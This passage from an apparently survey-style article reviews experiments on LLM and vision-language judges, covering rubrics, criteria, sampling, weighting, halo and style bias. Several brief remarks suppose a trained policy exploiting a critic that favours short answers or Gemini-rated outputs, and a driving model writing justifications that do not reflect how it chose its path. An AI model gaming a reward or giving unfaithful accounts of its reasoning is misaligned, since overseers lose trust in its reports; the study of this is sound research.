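The rubric raised the average of the four scores from 79.1% to 84.0%, mostly by improving the safety and hard chat scores. Thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before its verdict, raised the average to 89.7% and beat the rubric on every score except safety.

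That exception makes sense because a capable judge can work out whether a proof is valid, but it has to be told which refusals a particular developer considers overcautious. The safety rubrics describe what a correct refusal contains, penalise hedging and discourage refusing harmless requests. However, the experimenters chose these rubrics according to the subset being judged. If every request in a subset deserves a refusal, a rubric about refusing well reveals much of the answer, and the 11-point gain would be smaller in ordinary use.

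Smaller models benefited less from the rubric. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 12.9 points on safety but lost 2.4 on reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues describe the safety gain as consistent across model sizes, yet the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 47.8% to 44.0% on safety. Its safety judgements were no better than chance even without the rubric, so it may not have been able to apply one.

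Longer instructions can also interfere with the answer format. On reasoning questions, the smallest model failed to give a readable verdict 16.4% of the time with the rubric and 7.5% without it. The largest model failed 3.4% of the time with the rubric and 0.7% without it. If Jayarao and colleagues scored these failures as errors, the rubric may have improved judgement on reasoning questions more than the table suggests, and a developer could recover the difference by fixing the output format.

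The reported results for thinking mode use only the bare prompt. Perhaps the most useful next step is to test whether a rubric still helps a judge that already reasons at length, since many current judges do.

### Criteria for a single request

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested much more specific instructions. They used BIGGENBench, a collection of open-ended tasks in which each request has its own hand-written criteria and a reference answer. The criteria name the quality to assess and describe what a response needs to earn each mark from 1 to 5. Yamauchi and colleagues removed these parts in turn and measured how closely the judge's marks correlated with those of human graders. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship.

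| What the prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Adding criteria to a prompt with no other aids raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.151 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 0.235. When the judge already had a reference answer, the same criteria added only 0.075 and 0.086. The judge can evidently get much of the same information from a good answer. Llama, the weaker judge, gained more in both cases. The Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern, but Llama is far larger than any of them and probably capable enough to follow the rubric.

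Describing only the lowest and highest marks worked about as well as describing all five, which would save a rubric writer from having to define the difference between a 3 and a 4. When GPT-4o had criteria and a reference answer, explaining itself before giving a mark made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.666 compared with 0.664 for a mark alone. When it had neither, explaining itself first raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487.

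GPT-4o's marks were almost equally consistent with the criteria (0.908) and without them (0.909), on a scale where 1 means that repeated marks agree perfectly. A developer who measured only consistency would have concluded that the criteria had no effect.

These gains are hard to compare with Lail and Markham's, because a correlation doesn't convert into a percentage of right verdicts. They may also be circular, because if the human graders worked from the same criteria, giving those criteria to the judge partly tells it how the graders had to mark. That would be fine for a developer who wants the judge to apply a house standard, but the gains would be weaker evidence that the judge had become better at recognising quality in general.

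### Better instructions or more samples?

Running the judge several times and averaging its marks is an alternative to writing criteria that takes no thought and works on any task. In Lail and Markham's experiment, averaging two marks per response raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 77.3%, more than the category sentence did, and averaging eight raised it to 81.5%. Adding the sentence cost about 1.1 times as much as the baseline. Averaging eight marks cost only 5.0 times as much as the baseline because the provider charges for the prompt once.

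But counting ties as mistakes favours averaging even more than it favours criteria. Averaging eight marks reduced ties by 15.9 points, of which 9.8 became right answers and 6.1 became wrong ones. If every tie had earned half a point, averaging would have gained about 1.9 points and the sentence 1.5, a difference that hardly justifies paying five times as much. This is the extreme case, but it shows how much the comparison depends on how ties are scored.

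The two other experiments favour criteria over repeated sampling. For Jayarao and colleagues' largest model, sampling three verdicts raised the average by 0.9 points and tripled the computation, whereas the rubric raised it by 4.9 points with about 30% more computation. The rubric did better than sampling on three of the four parts and worse on easy chat. When Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full prompt, its single most likely mark had a correlation of 0.635, compared with 0.591 for the average of five sampled marks without the criteria. For Llama, the correlations were 0.593 and 0.555.

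The format of the verdict probably explains some of the disagreement. A judge that gives whole-number marks often rates two responses equally, and averaging repeated marks can separate them. A judge that has to pick a winner produces no ties, so repeating the question helps only when its choice varies between runs. Yamauchi and colleagues' results fit this account. The mean of five marks correlated better with human graders than the majority vote did (0.666 against 0.647 for GPT-4o with the full prompt).

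The content of the criteria also matters. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of the judge's existing view, but it can't add information about which details a particular answer needs. A marking scheme written for that request can. A sentence reminding GPT-5.4 to check facts provides little new information, which helps explain why sampling competes well with such reminders.

Developers can combine the category sentence with averaging, and the benefits partly add up. With eight marks averaged, the sentence still raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.1 points. It raised GPT-5.4 mini's by 2.3 points, from 79.2% to 81.5%. That equals the larger model's score with eight marks and no sentence, at about a quarter of the price. When Lail and Markham also put a scored example in the prompt, the larger model's accuracy with eight marks was 82.6%, a point lower than with the sentence alone.

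### Measured harm and untested advice

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tests models that answer requests, not models that judge answers. With generic rules appended to the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B passed 9 of 30 tests of answering from supplied sources, down from 26. The same rules raised its score on extracting structured data from 4 to 22 out of 30, and Llama 3 8B's score on answering from sources from 19 to 22. The experiment used only two small models and 30 cases per task, up to half of them generated from templates, so the sizes of these changes aren't a reliable guide to other models or tasks. It does show that an instruction can help with one task and hurt another, and Sonnet's results on mathematics suggest that the same is true for judges.

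Commey also considers it vague to ask only which response is better, and recommends a prompt that asks for marks on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, with a brief justification of each. Commey didn't test either prompt on labelled pairs. The recommended prompt also changes the criteria, the scoring and the explanation together, so a developer who saw an improvement wouldn't know which change caused it. Jayarao and colleagues' results with rubrics support the advice for safety and hard chat, but in Zhou and colleagues' test of a generic list, which is closer to Commey's proposal, five of six judges did worse with the longer list.

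## What must a judge know to check truthfulness, groundedness, logical validity and efficiency?

A judging prompt can name a quality without giving the judge a way to check it. A judge told to prefer the truthful answer about when a bridge opened still has to know the year. This may be one reason written criteria help so unevenly.

*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts truthfulness, groundedness, logical validity and efficiency into a single prompt. The paper's critic, also called PhyCritic, compares answers to questions about videos of robots and traffic. The prompt describes each criterion in a sentence or two and tells the critic to check the final answer separately.

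The most useful figures on how well judges handle such criteria one at a time come from *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with the same first author. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses to questions about images, judging one criterion at a time. Three of them labelled each pair, and a label survived only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third saw a tie. Twenty-five models then judged the pairs in the same way. These are the results for reasoning questions, such as maths problems and puzzles:

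| Criterion | Pairs | Best judge | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, no hallucination | 58 | 84.2% (o3) | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Visual grounding | 81 | 79.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 61.7% | 46.9% |
| Logic | 86 | 75.6% (o4-mini) | 67.4% | 52.3% |
| Efficiency | 109 | 88.1% (o4-mini) | 84.4% | 65.1% |

The pair counts follow from the published percentages and are small. Ten percentage points on factuality is only six pairs. The test is also deliberately hard, because the researchers discarded every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all preferred the same response. This probably lowers GPT-4o's scores in particular. None of these judges is newer than 2025, so current models would probably do better.

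### Truthfulness

A response is truthful if every factual claim in it is correct. To check this, a judge has to pick out the claims and compare each with its own knowledge or a reference answer.

In one of PhyCritic's examples, the judge has neither. A delivery truck stands in the left lane, and the question is what the driver should do next. One response recommends stopping until the truck moves and the other recommends driving on, which is the reference answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that PhyCritic started from, assessed both responses under the four criteria and approved them on every one. It called both final answers accurate, although they contradict each other, then chose the wrong response because it was "more comprehensive and structured". Xiong and colleagues picked this case to show off their own critic, but judges are known to choose on presentation when they can't tell which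 answer is true.

The simplest remedy is to give the judge the correct answer, which also improved agreement with human graders in Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment. A prompt in *TruthRL* (2025) has a slot for the correct answer alongside the question and the reasoning to be judged, but its numbered steps mention only whether the reasoning is relevant, precise and to the point. A judge that followed only those steps could approve reasoning that is precise but false, so it has to rely mostly on the reference answer to catch falsehoods.

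If no reference exists, the judge can try to solve the problem first. PhyCritic writes its own answer before it compares the two responses. When Xiong and colleagues trained a version without this step, its accuracy on their 225-pair test fell from 68.0% to 64.4%, a difference of eight pairs. They also found that PhyCritic's verdicts were much more likely to be right when its own answer was right. But a judge that gets the problem wrong will tend to favour a response that makes the same mistake, so solving first helps least on questions that the judge finds as hard as the policy does. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that training the critic this way also requires correct answers to the training questions.

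The factuality scores in the table fit this account fairly well. Three OpenAI models that reason at length (o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini) scored between 79% and 84%, and no other judge scored above 71%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons at length, scored only 69.0%.

### Groundedness

A response is grounded if the source supports every claim the response makes about it. Suppose the tenant's lease from earlier misprints the rent. A summary that repeats the misprint is grounded, although the figure is wrong. Adding a correct fact about deposit law makes the summary ungrounded if the lease doesn't mention that fact. The judge needs the lease and has to check the summary against it claim by claim, because one invented sentence among nine sound ones is easy to miss.

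A judge that has the source image may still misread it. In another of PhyCritic's examples, two responses disagree about whether a tissue box is green or white. The box is green, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the picture contained no green, assessed both responses for completeness, clarity and relevance, and chose the response that said white.

Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that perception limited VLM judges more than reasoning did. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because only the perception pairs come from parts of the test chosen to be hard for small models. The conclusion also no longer fits every judge. In their comparison of PhyCritic with other models, Xiong and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.2%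 on the hallucination pairs and 74.4% on the reasoning pairs.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) built a critic called Pinocchio to check the written reasoning of a self-driving model. Before it plans a path, the driving model describes the scene, justifies a move and names a manoeuvre, such as yielding or turning right. Pinocchio makes five separate checks of this reasoning, each with the verdict "consistent" or "inconsistent", rather than giving it one overall mark.

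The training examples came from expert driving with written reasoning, from the driving model's own output, and from reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled them using the camera view, a bird's-eye plot of the path and a record of the car's speed. To check those labels, four people independently labelled 100 examples. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM, to reproduce Gemini's verdicts, and tested it on 250 held-out labels.

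| What has to be consistent | Gemini matched the human majority | Agreement between people (κ) | Pinocchio's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 78 of 90 | 0.475 | 0.81 |
| Description and justification | 79 of 91 | 0.526 | 0.78 |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 90 of 95 | 0.685 | 0.94 |
| Manoeuvre and path | 83 of 94 | 0.600 | 0.88 |
| Justification and path | 83 of 94 | 0.587 | 0.90 |

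Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Balanced accuracy averages a critic's accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases, so a critic that always answers "consistent" scores 0.50. Pinocchio's overall figure was 0.87.

Only the check of the description against the scene tests groundedness in the strict sense, and people agreed least on that check. Gemini's score of 78 out of 90 may be slightly too high. Four annotators can split evenly, which would explain why fewer than 100 examples have a majority, and the tied examples are probably the hardest. Pinocchio's scores seem to measure how well it copies Gemini, so they don't directly show how often people would agree with it.

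Foutter and colleagues then used Pinocchio as a reward. For each of the five checks, they took the logarithm of the probability that Pinocchio assigned to "consistent", then summed the logarithms. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum is about −2.7, so a single clear contradiction lowers the reward far more than slight doubt on every check. The full reward also included the accuracy of the path and a term for following the format.

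On about 20,000 German driving scenes, the driving model passed all five checks 61.4% of the time after this training, compared with 43.4% when the reward covered only the path, but its paths were about 4% less accurate. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the consistency of the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. In 66 scenes altered to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist, the model trained with Pinocchio both recognised the hazard and responded consistently 7.6% of the time (five scenes), compared with 4.5% (three scenes) for the path-only model.

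A reward from an untrained VLM that compared the driving model's reasoning with an expert's did better on grounding, with 76.9% of scene descriptions passing, compared with 69.2% under Pinocchio. Foutter and colleagues attribute Pinocchio's weaker accuracy to the two checks that depend most on the scene. The expert's reasoning probably also helped the VLM, since Pinocchio had no such reference.

The researchers point out that even reasoning that passes all five checks may not explain the car's behaviour. The model could choose a path in some other way and then write a justification to match.

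### Logical validity

Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. A judge that checks only the answer will approve the solution.

PhyCritic's prompt describes logical validity as a consistent, step-by-step progression. A more usable definition is that each step must follow from the question or from earlier steps. To check this, the judge needs to see the steps and know which inferences the subject allows. A solution can be logically valid even if one of its premises is false. For example, a solution that misreads a 3 in a diagram as an 8 and then calculates correctly fails on groundedness but not on logical validity. A judge that confuses the two criteria will penalise the same mistake twice.

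Checking every step gets harder as solutions get longer. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent. It will pass 82% of sound ten-step solutions but only 55% of sound thirty-step ones. This might partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less accurate on mathematics when Lail and Markham told it to check the steps.

Many test sets can't show whether a judge checks a response's reasoning. Each pair in PhyCritic's own benchmark has one response with the right final answer and one with a wrong one, so a judge could score 100% without reading the reasoning. The training labels have the same limitation, so a critic isn't rewarded for noticing a bad step behind a correct answer.

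The reasoning part of Multi-Crit removes the shortcut by keeping only pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. Its definition of logic covers contradictions, unjustified leaps and whether the answer matches the reasoning. The best judge of logic, o4-mini, agreed with the human labels on 75.6% of pairs. The top score was higher on each of the other four reasoning criteria, which are truthfulness, groundedness, efficiency and how well a response explores alternatives.

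*VLRMBench* (2025) tests the skill more directly. In one task, the model has to find the error in faulty reasoning steps and explain its cause, and in another it has to correct the error. Both tasks start from reasoning known to contain a mistake, but a critic rewarding a policy also has to detect whether there is a mistake at all and avoid marking sound steps as wrong.

### Efficiency

To assess efficiency, a judge must know which parts of a response the reader could do without, and the request often doesn't include that information. A cook who asks "What is 350°F in Celsius?" needs only "about 177°C", but a student who asks the same question and has to show the conversion also needs the formula and the working.

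A judge could call a response efficient if removing any part of it would leave the reader worse off. PhyCritic's prompt rules out unnecessary repetition and irrelevant information but allows "thoughtful self-correction". This exception matters when judging a model's reasoning, where going back to fix a mistake adds words for a good reason. But the judge must decide which corrections are thoughtful, and the prompt doesn't specify who the reader is.

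Efficiency also fits poorly with the usual default instructions. The prompt in *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for VLM judges, combines the six default qualities, including depth and level of detail, with an instruction to ignore length. A judge that followed this prompt perfectly would have no reason to prefer the one-line answer for the cook. Ignoring length counters length bias, but a judge assessing efficiency must count some extra length as a fault.

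Judges appear to do very well on efficiency in Multi-Crit, where o4-mini scored 88.1% and even GPT-4o scored 84.4%. But the researchers say that response length largely drives these judgements, and they leave efficiency out when they compare judges' accuracy with human agreement. A program that always picked the shorter response might score nearly as well, but they don't report that baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the 88.1% reflects an ability to tell padding from necessary detail. This matters for training because a policy can leave out steps the reader needs and still score well with a critic that simply prefers short responses.

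### Scoring one response or comparing two

The best format for a judge may depend on the criterion. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested a pointwise and a pairwise critic trained from the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The pointwise critic was more accurate on VL-RewardBench overall (52.9% against 47.4%) and led by 9.1 points on hallucination, but the pairwise critic did better on reasoning, with 60.0%.

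A plausible explanation is that a judge can check a claim against an image without seeing a second response, and a fluent second response may only distract it, while on a maths problem, the point where two solutions diverge is a good place to look for the error. But both critics were close to 50% overall, and the comparison covers only the examples where a program could extract the pointwise scores.

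By contrast, *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) found that a judge assessing the truthfulness of answers to questions about images did better on 812 test examples when it followed its critique with a choice between the responses rather than a score. The scores were inconsistent and changed with minor details of the responses. The judge was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on 7,100 critiques and preference labels that GPT-4o had generated with the help of human annotations.

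Multi-Crit offers some support for the older result. LLaVA-Critic-7B, from the family of critics that Li and colleagues tested, was right 29.8% of the time when comparing open-ended responses for hallucination, while the model it was trained from was right 43.1% of the time. The studies differ in their models, training data and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. A developer choosing a format for a groundedness critic would do better to try both formats on a few hundred labelled examples than to rely on the 2024 result.

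### Taking criteria out

Xiong and colleagues removed all of PhyCritic's criteria from the prompt at once and trained the critic again. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 63.9% on their own benchmark, or about nine pairs in 225, and from 57.3% to 55.1% on VL-RewardBench. The criteria seem to have helped, although the first gap is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Because the criteria were removed together, we can't tell which of them affected the verdicts. Truthfulness may have accounted for the whole gain and efficiency for none, which is quite possible when the correctness of the final answer decides every label.

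Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) removed criteria one at a time from a five-criterion judging rubric in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. A model had written the five criteria by using labelled logs to revise a general rubric. They used τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that change orders and bookings. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the log of a conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded, and a check of the final database gives the true outcome.

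| Rubric | Accuracy | Failed agents that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 0.774 | 6 of 52 |
| Without request fulfilment | 0.758 | 7 of 52 |
| Without tool usage | 0.790 | 5 of 52 |
| Without authentication, order verification or user communication (one at a time) | 0.774 | 6 of 52 |

Quinn and colleagues conclude that request fulfilment, which requires explicit confirmation from the user, does most to stop the judge from passing failed agents. But the test contains only 62 logs, and each change in the table comes from a single log. The judge was also weak to begin with, recognising two of the ten successful agents. A judge that failed every agent would have had an accuracy of 0.839.

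A removal test can also make a useful criterion look useless if another criterion covers the same evidence. In one log, a booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", and the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge passed the agent with the general rubric but correctly failed it with the new one, under three criteria: authentication, order verification and request fulfilment. Removing any one of these would probably not change the verdict. Testing each criterion alone would help to distinguish redundant criteria from useless ones.

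The log also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a judge applies a criterion properly. The judge gave the right verdict, but at least one of its reasons was wrong. It cited authentication, which confirms who the customer is, whereas Quinn and colleagues describe a problem with the payment.

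## Do judges apply the criteria they are given?

Judges usually follow a single clear criterion, even when it favours a response they would otherwise have rejected. They are less reliable when a prompt lists several criteria that favour different responses, partly because many prompts don't specify how to resolve the conflict.

### From several criteria to one verdict

In this invented example, a critic marks two responses from 1 to 5 on PhyCritic's four criteria:

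| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 4 | 4 |
| Groundedness | 5 | 3 |
| Logical validity | 4 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 5 |
| Total, equal weights | 14 | 16 |
| Total, groundedness counted three times | 24 | 22 |

With equal weights, B wins by 16 to 14. Doubling the weight of groundedness produces a tie at 19, and tripling it makes A the winner by 24 to 22. A developer who cares only slightly more about groundedness than about the other criteria would still want B.

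A developer could instead count the checks that each response passes. Both responses pass three checks if the pass mark is 4, but B passes all four and wins if the pass mark is 3. The developer could also rank the criteria in strict order of priority, so that a criterion matters only if the responses tie on everything above it. With truthfulness first, A wins if groundedness comes second, and B wins if efficiency does. Finally, the developer can ask for a single overall judgement and leave the judge to combine the criteria. A prompt that lists the four criteria without weights does this, even if its author intended an equally weighted sum.

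The choice also affects what a policy learns. Under equal weights, B's brevity more than makes up for its weaker grounding, so training could push the policy towards short answers with some unsupported claims. A strict order of priority prevents brevity from making up for weaker grounding, but efficiency would then affect the reward only when responses tie on every higher-priority criterion.

A different problem with counting passes is that the result depends on how harsh the judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark student essays that already had human marks. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on those from Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct for its average harshness cut that share to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on the human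 marks. GRPO cancels harshness that lowers every total equally, but it can't recover the difference between two responses that have both failed a check.

### Does style decide the verdict?

In 2024, judges left to choose their own weights seemed to care mostly about style. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for a preference on each of five criteria, without saying how to prioritise them. Across four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average correlations with the overall score were:

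| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts. A judge's overall preference might have influenced its style score instead. The models also ranged from the tiny OPT-125M to versions of GPT, and a much stronger model tends to do better on most criteria, which could also produce these correlations.

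A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96% and compressing the answers cut it by 63%, but changing one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. The small penalty for errors is harder to interpret than the large one for sarcasm, because the judge may have lacked the knowledge to detect the errors. The factual edit also changed only one claim, while the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole answer.

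A follow-up used the same five criteria to ask how well a judge's own scores predict its overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, fitted a weighted sum to each judge's output:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined the criteria in a more complicated way. If a judge applied any fixed weights consistently, the error would be small. But even the better version left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, 45% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 71% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's. With DeepSeek's reasoning turned off, the figure was close to 90%.

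Some of that variation may be legitimate. The researchers instructed judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge that did this well would change its weights from question to question. The researchers also recorded unreadable verdicts as ties, which adds noise. Even so, sensible reweighting seems unlikely to account for most of DeepSeek's 90%.

The follow-up also suggests caution about the 0.999 correlation for style. When the researchers converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the weighted sum explained 99.8% of the variation, because combining hundreds of verdicts hid the inconsistency in individual ones. If the 2024 correlations also compare whole models, as they appear to, style may have influenced individual verdicts much less than the 0.999 implies. Training uses a critic's individual verdicts as rewards, so the inconsistency matters more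 for training than for a leaderboard.

Conciseness again had little influence on the overall verdict, and the model rankings for most pairs of criteria were almost identical, with correlations above 0.93. So the pattern lasted into 2025, at least in small or older judges. The 2025 review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* also reports that judges often substitute their own reading of a criterion and weight criteria unequally, but it relies on earlier experiments.

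### Do newer judges keep criteria apart?

Sunkavalli's essay experiment included newer judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6. It measured halo, the tendency for a general impression to influence scores on separate criteria. A marker who likes an essay's argument might also mark its grammar generously. Good essays often have both a strong argument and good grammar, so Sunkavalli first used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's harshness, then calculated how strongly the remaining variation in scores was correlated across criteria.

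On 977 Portuguese essays scored on five criteria, this correlation averaged 0.26. It was 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Trained people may be no better. On one set of English essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, while the two human markers had 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the median judge had 0.37 and the people had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the comparison as unresolved because his original, preregistered analysis pointed the other way and the figures depend heavily on how the model is calibrated. Halo also doesn't measure whether style still dominates an overall verdict, so this experiment doesn't test that part of the 2024 result for the newest judges.

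Multi-Crit tests whether judges can assess criteria separately when people's preferences on those criteria favour different responses in the same pair. For example, people might have preferred one response for its logic and the other for its efficiency. Xiong and colleagues selected pairs mainly for such conflicts, which appear in 315 of the 425 pairs. A judge that chose the same response on every criterion would get at least one criterion wrong on every conflicting pair.

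The strongest judges got every criterion right on 32.8% of open-ended pairs and 53.2% of reasoning pairs. Their accuracy on individual criteria was higher than these figures suggest, because each pair has about 3.3 labelled criteria on average. If verdicts were independent and each right 72% of the time, a judge would get every criterion right on roughly a third of pairs, compared with about a tenth by guessing. The judges were separating the criteria to some extent, but a developer who needs every component of a reward to be right would still see many errors. Critics trained on overall preferences improved at visual grounding, but not at criteria in general.

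### Criteria that oppose the usual preference

A criterion can also ask for something that people don't usually prefer, such as a plain answer where most would choose a colourful one. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, built a test of this from 10,794 human comparisons of responses to creative and everyday requests. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would favour the first response and another that would favour the second. Judges then compared the responses under criteria that supported the original user's choice and under criteria that opposed it. On topics that the researchers had held back for testing, the accuracies were:

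| Judge | Criteria support the user's choice | Criteria oppose it | Criteria oppose it, with some replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.5% |

If a judge ignored the criteria, it would give the same verdict under both sets, and its accuracies in the first two columns would add up to 100%. Qwen3-4B's accuracies did so when the prompt contained no criteria (59.5% and 40.5%). With criteria, it correctly chose the less popular response 78.6% of the time, so the criteria made a large difference.

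But every untrained judge in the table did worse when the criteria opposed the user's choice. GPT-4.1 lost 6.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11.8. Jia and colleagues think that models learn common preferences in training and partly rely on them when judging. GPT-4o may also have written less convincing criteria for the weaker response. The trained Qwen3-4B is evidence against this second explanation, because it showed almost no gap, so the criteria must have contained enough information to identify the right response. However, GPT-4o wrote the criteria for both training and testing, so Qwen3-4B may also have learned patterns in GPT-4o's criteria.

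The last column is closest to the invented example, because each response meets some of the criteria. The researchers replaced some of the criteria with ones that the other response met, but kept a majority of the originals and counted each criterion equally. GPT-4.1 then chose the wrong response more than a quarter of the time. A judge that gives one criterion more weight than another could fail this test while interpreting every criterion correctly. Stating the weights in the prompt might remove some of these errors, and would at least make clear which verdicts are mistakes.

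### One overall score or several?

A judge has less freedom when it must score each criterion separately and a fixed rule combines the scores. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with asking for one overall score, using two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, as judges.

The experiment covered three essay tasks and one instruction-following test. Trained people had given each essay an overall score, and other people had scored it on four or five criteria, such as organisation and word choice. The instruction-following test had 50 instructions with five responses each. Three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about the instruction's requirements.

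Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two markers rank each pair of items. τ is 1 if they always rank the pair the same way and −1 if they always disagree. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.6 means they agree on 80% of pairs. In the table below, the essay figures for separate criteria are averages across the criteria.

| Task | Judge | Overall score | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, with examples and context |
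|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1, an argument | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Essay 1, an argument | Llama | 0.576 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Essay 4, on a passage | GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| Essay 4, on a passage | Llama | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Essay 6, on a passage | GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Essay 6, on a passage | Llama | 0.666 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |
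| Instruction following | GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instruction following | Llama | 0.470 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

In seven of the eight rows, judges agreed with people more closely on the overall score than on the criteria. The exception is GPT-4o on the argumentative essay. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting the task helped there because the essay's overall rubric requires many complex decisions at once. But Llama used the same rubric and still did best with an overall score, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

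The table compares overall scores with people's overall scores, and criterion scores with people's criterion scores, so it doesn't show whether combined criteria can reproduce an overall human judgement. To test that for essays, the researchers used Pareto dominance, which ranks one essay above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule is very conservative. It wouldn't rank either A or B above the other in the invented example, and each added criterion can leave more pairs unranked.

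On the argumentative essay, GPT-4o's overall score had a τ of 0.437 with people's overall scores, compared with 0.279 for its combined criteria. Adding examples and context raised the τ for the combined criteria to 0.401. Llama's combined criteria also did worse than its overall score on this essay, at 0.467 compared with 0.576. The differences were much smaller on the other two essays, and on essay 4 Llama's combined criteria did slightly better, at 0.710 compared with 0.700. A perfect τ is unlikely under any rule for combining the criteria, because the separate criteria don't quite match the overall rubric. For the argumentative essay, the overall rubric excludes spelling and grammar, but one of the separate criteria covers writing conventions.

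For instruction following, Huynh and colleagues used the share of "yes" answers, which also did worse than an overall score. With one call per question, GPT-4o reached 0.474 and Llama 0.421, compared with 0.536 and 0.470 for the overall score. A simple count weights every requirement equally, so ignoring the main request lowers the score no more than forgetting a subtitle. Weights chosen to fit people's overall scores might do better, but the researchers didn't test any.

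### One call or several?

Asking for separate scores in a single call is cheaper than making one call per question, but the scores may be less reliable. On instruction following, using a single call cut τ from 0.464 to 0.167 for GPT-4o and from 0.445 to 0.166 for Llama. Both judges leaned heavily towards answering "yes" in a single call, and their answers were more like the experts' when each question had its own call.

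For essays, the benefit of scoring criteria in separate calls depended on the judge. Llama's agreement with people rose significantly on 11 of the 13 criteria and fell significantly on none. GPT-4o improved significantly on six criteria but got worse on four, and its average agreement barely changed (0.549 in one call, 0.552 in separate calls).

There is some evidence that separate calls reduce halo. When Sunkavalli gave six of the cheaper judges a separate call for each criterion, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, although one judge didn't improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main experiments to reduce halo. But GPT-4o's mixed results show that less halo doesn't always mean more accurate scores on every criterion. A good essay is often good in several ways, and a judge that sees only one criterion may lose useful context.

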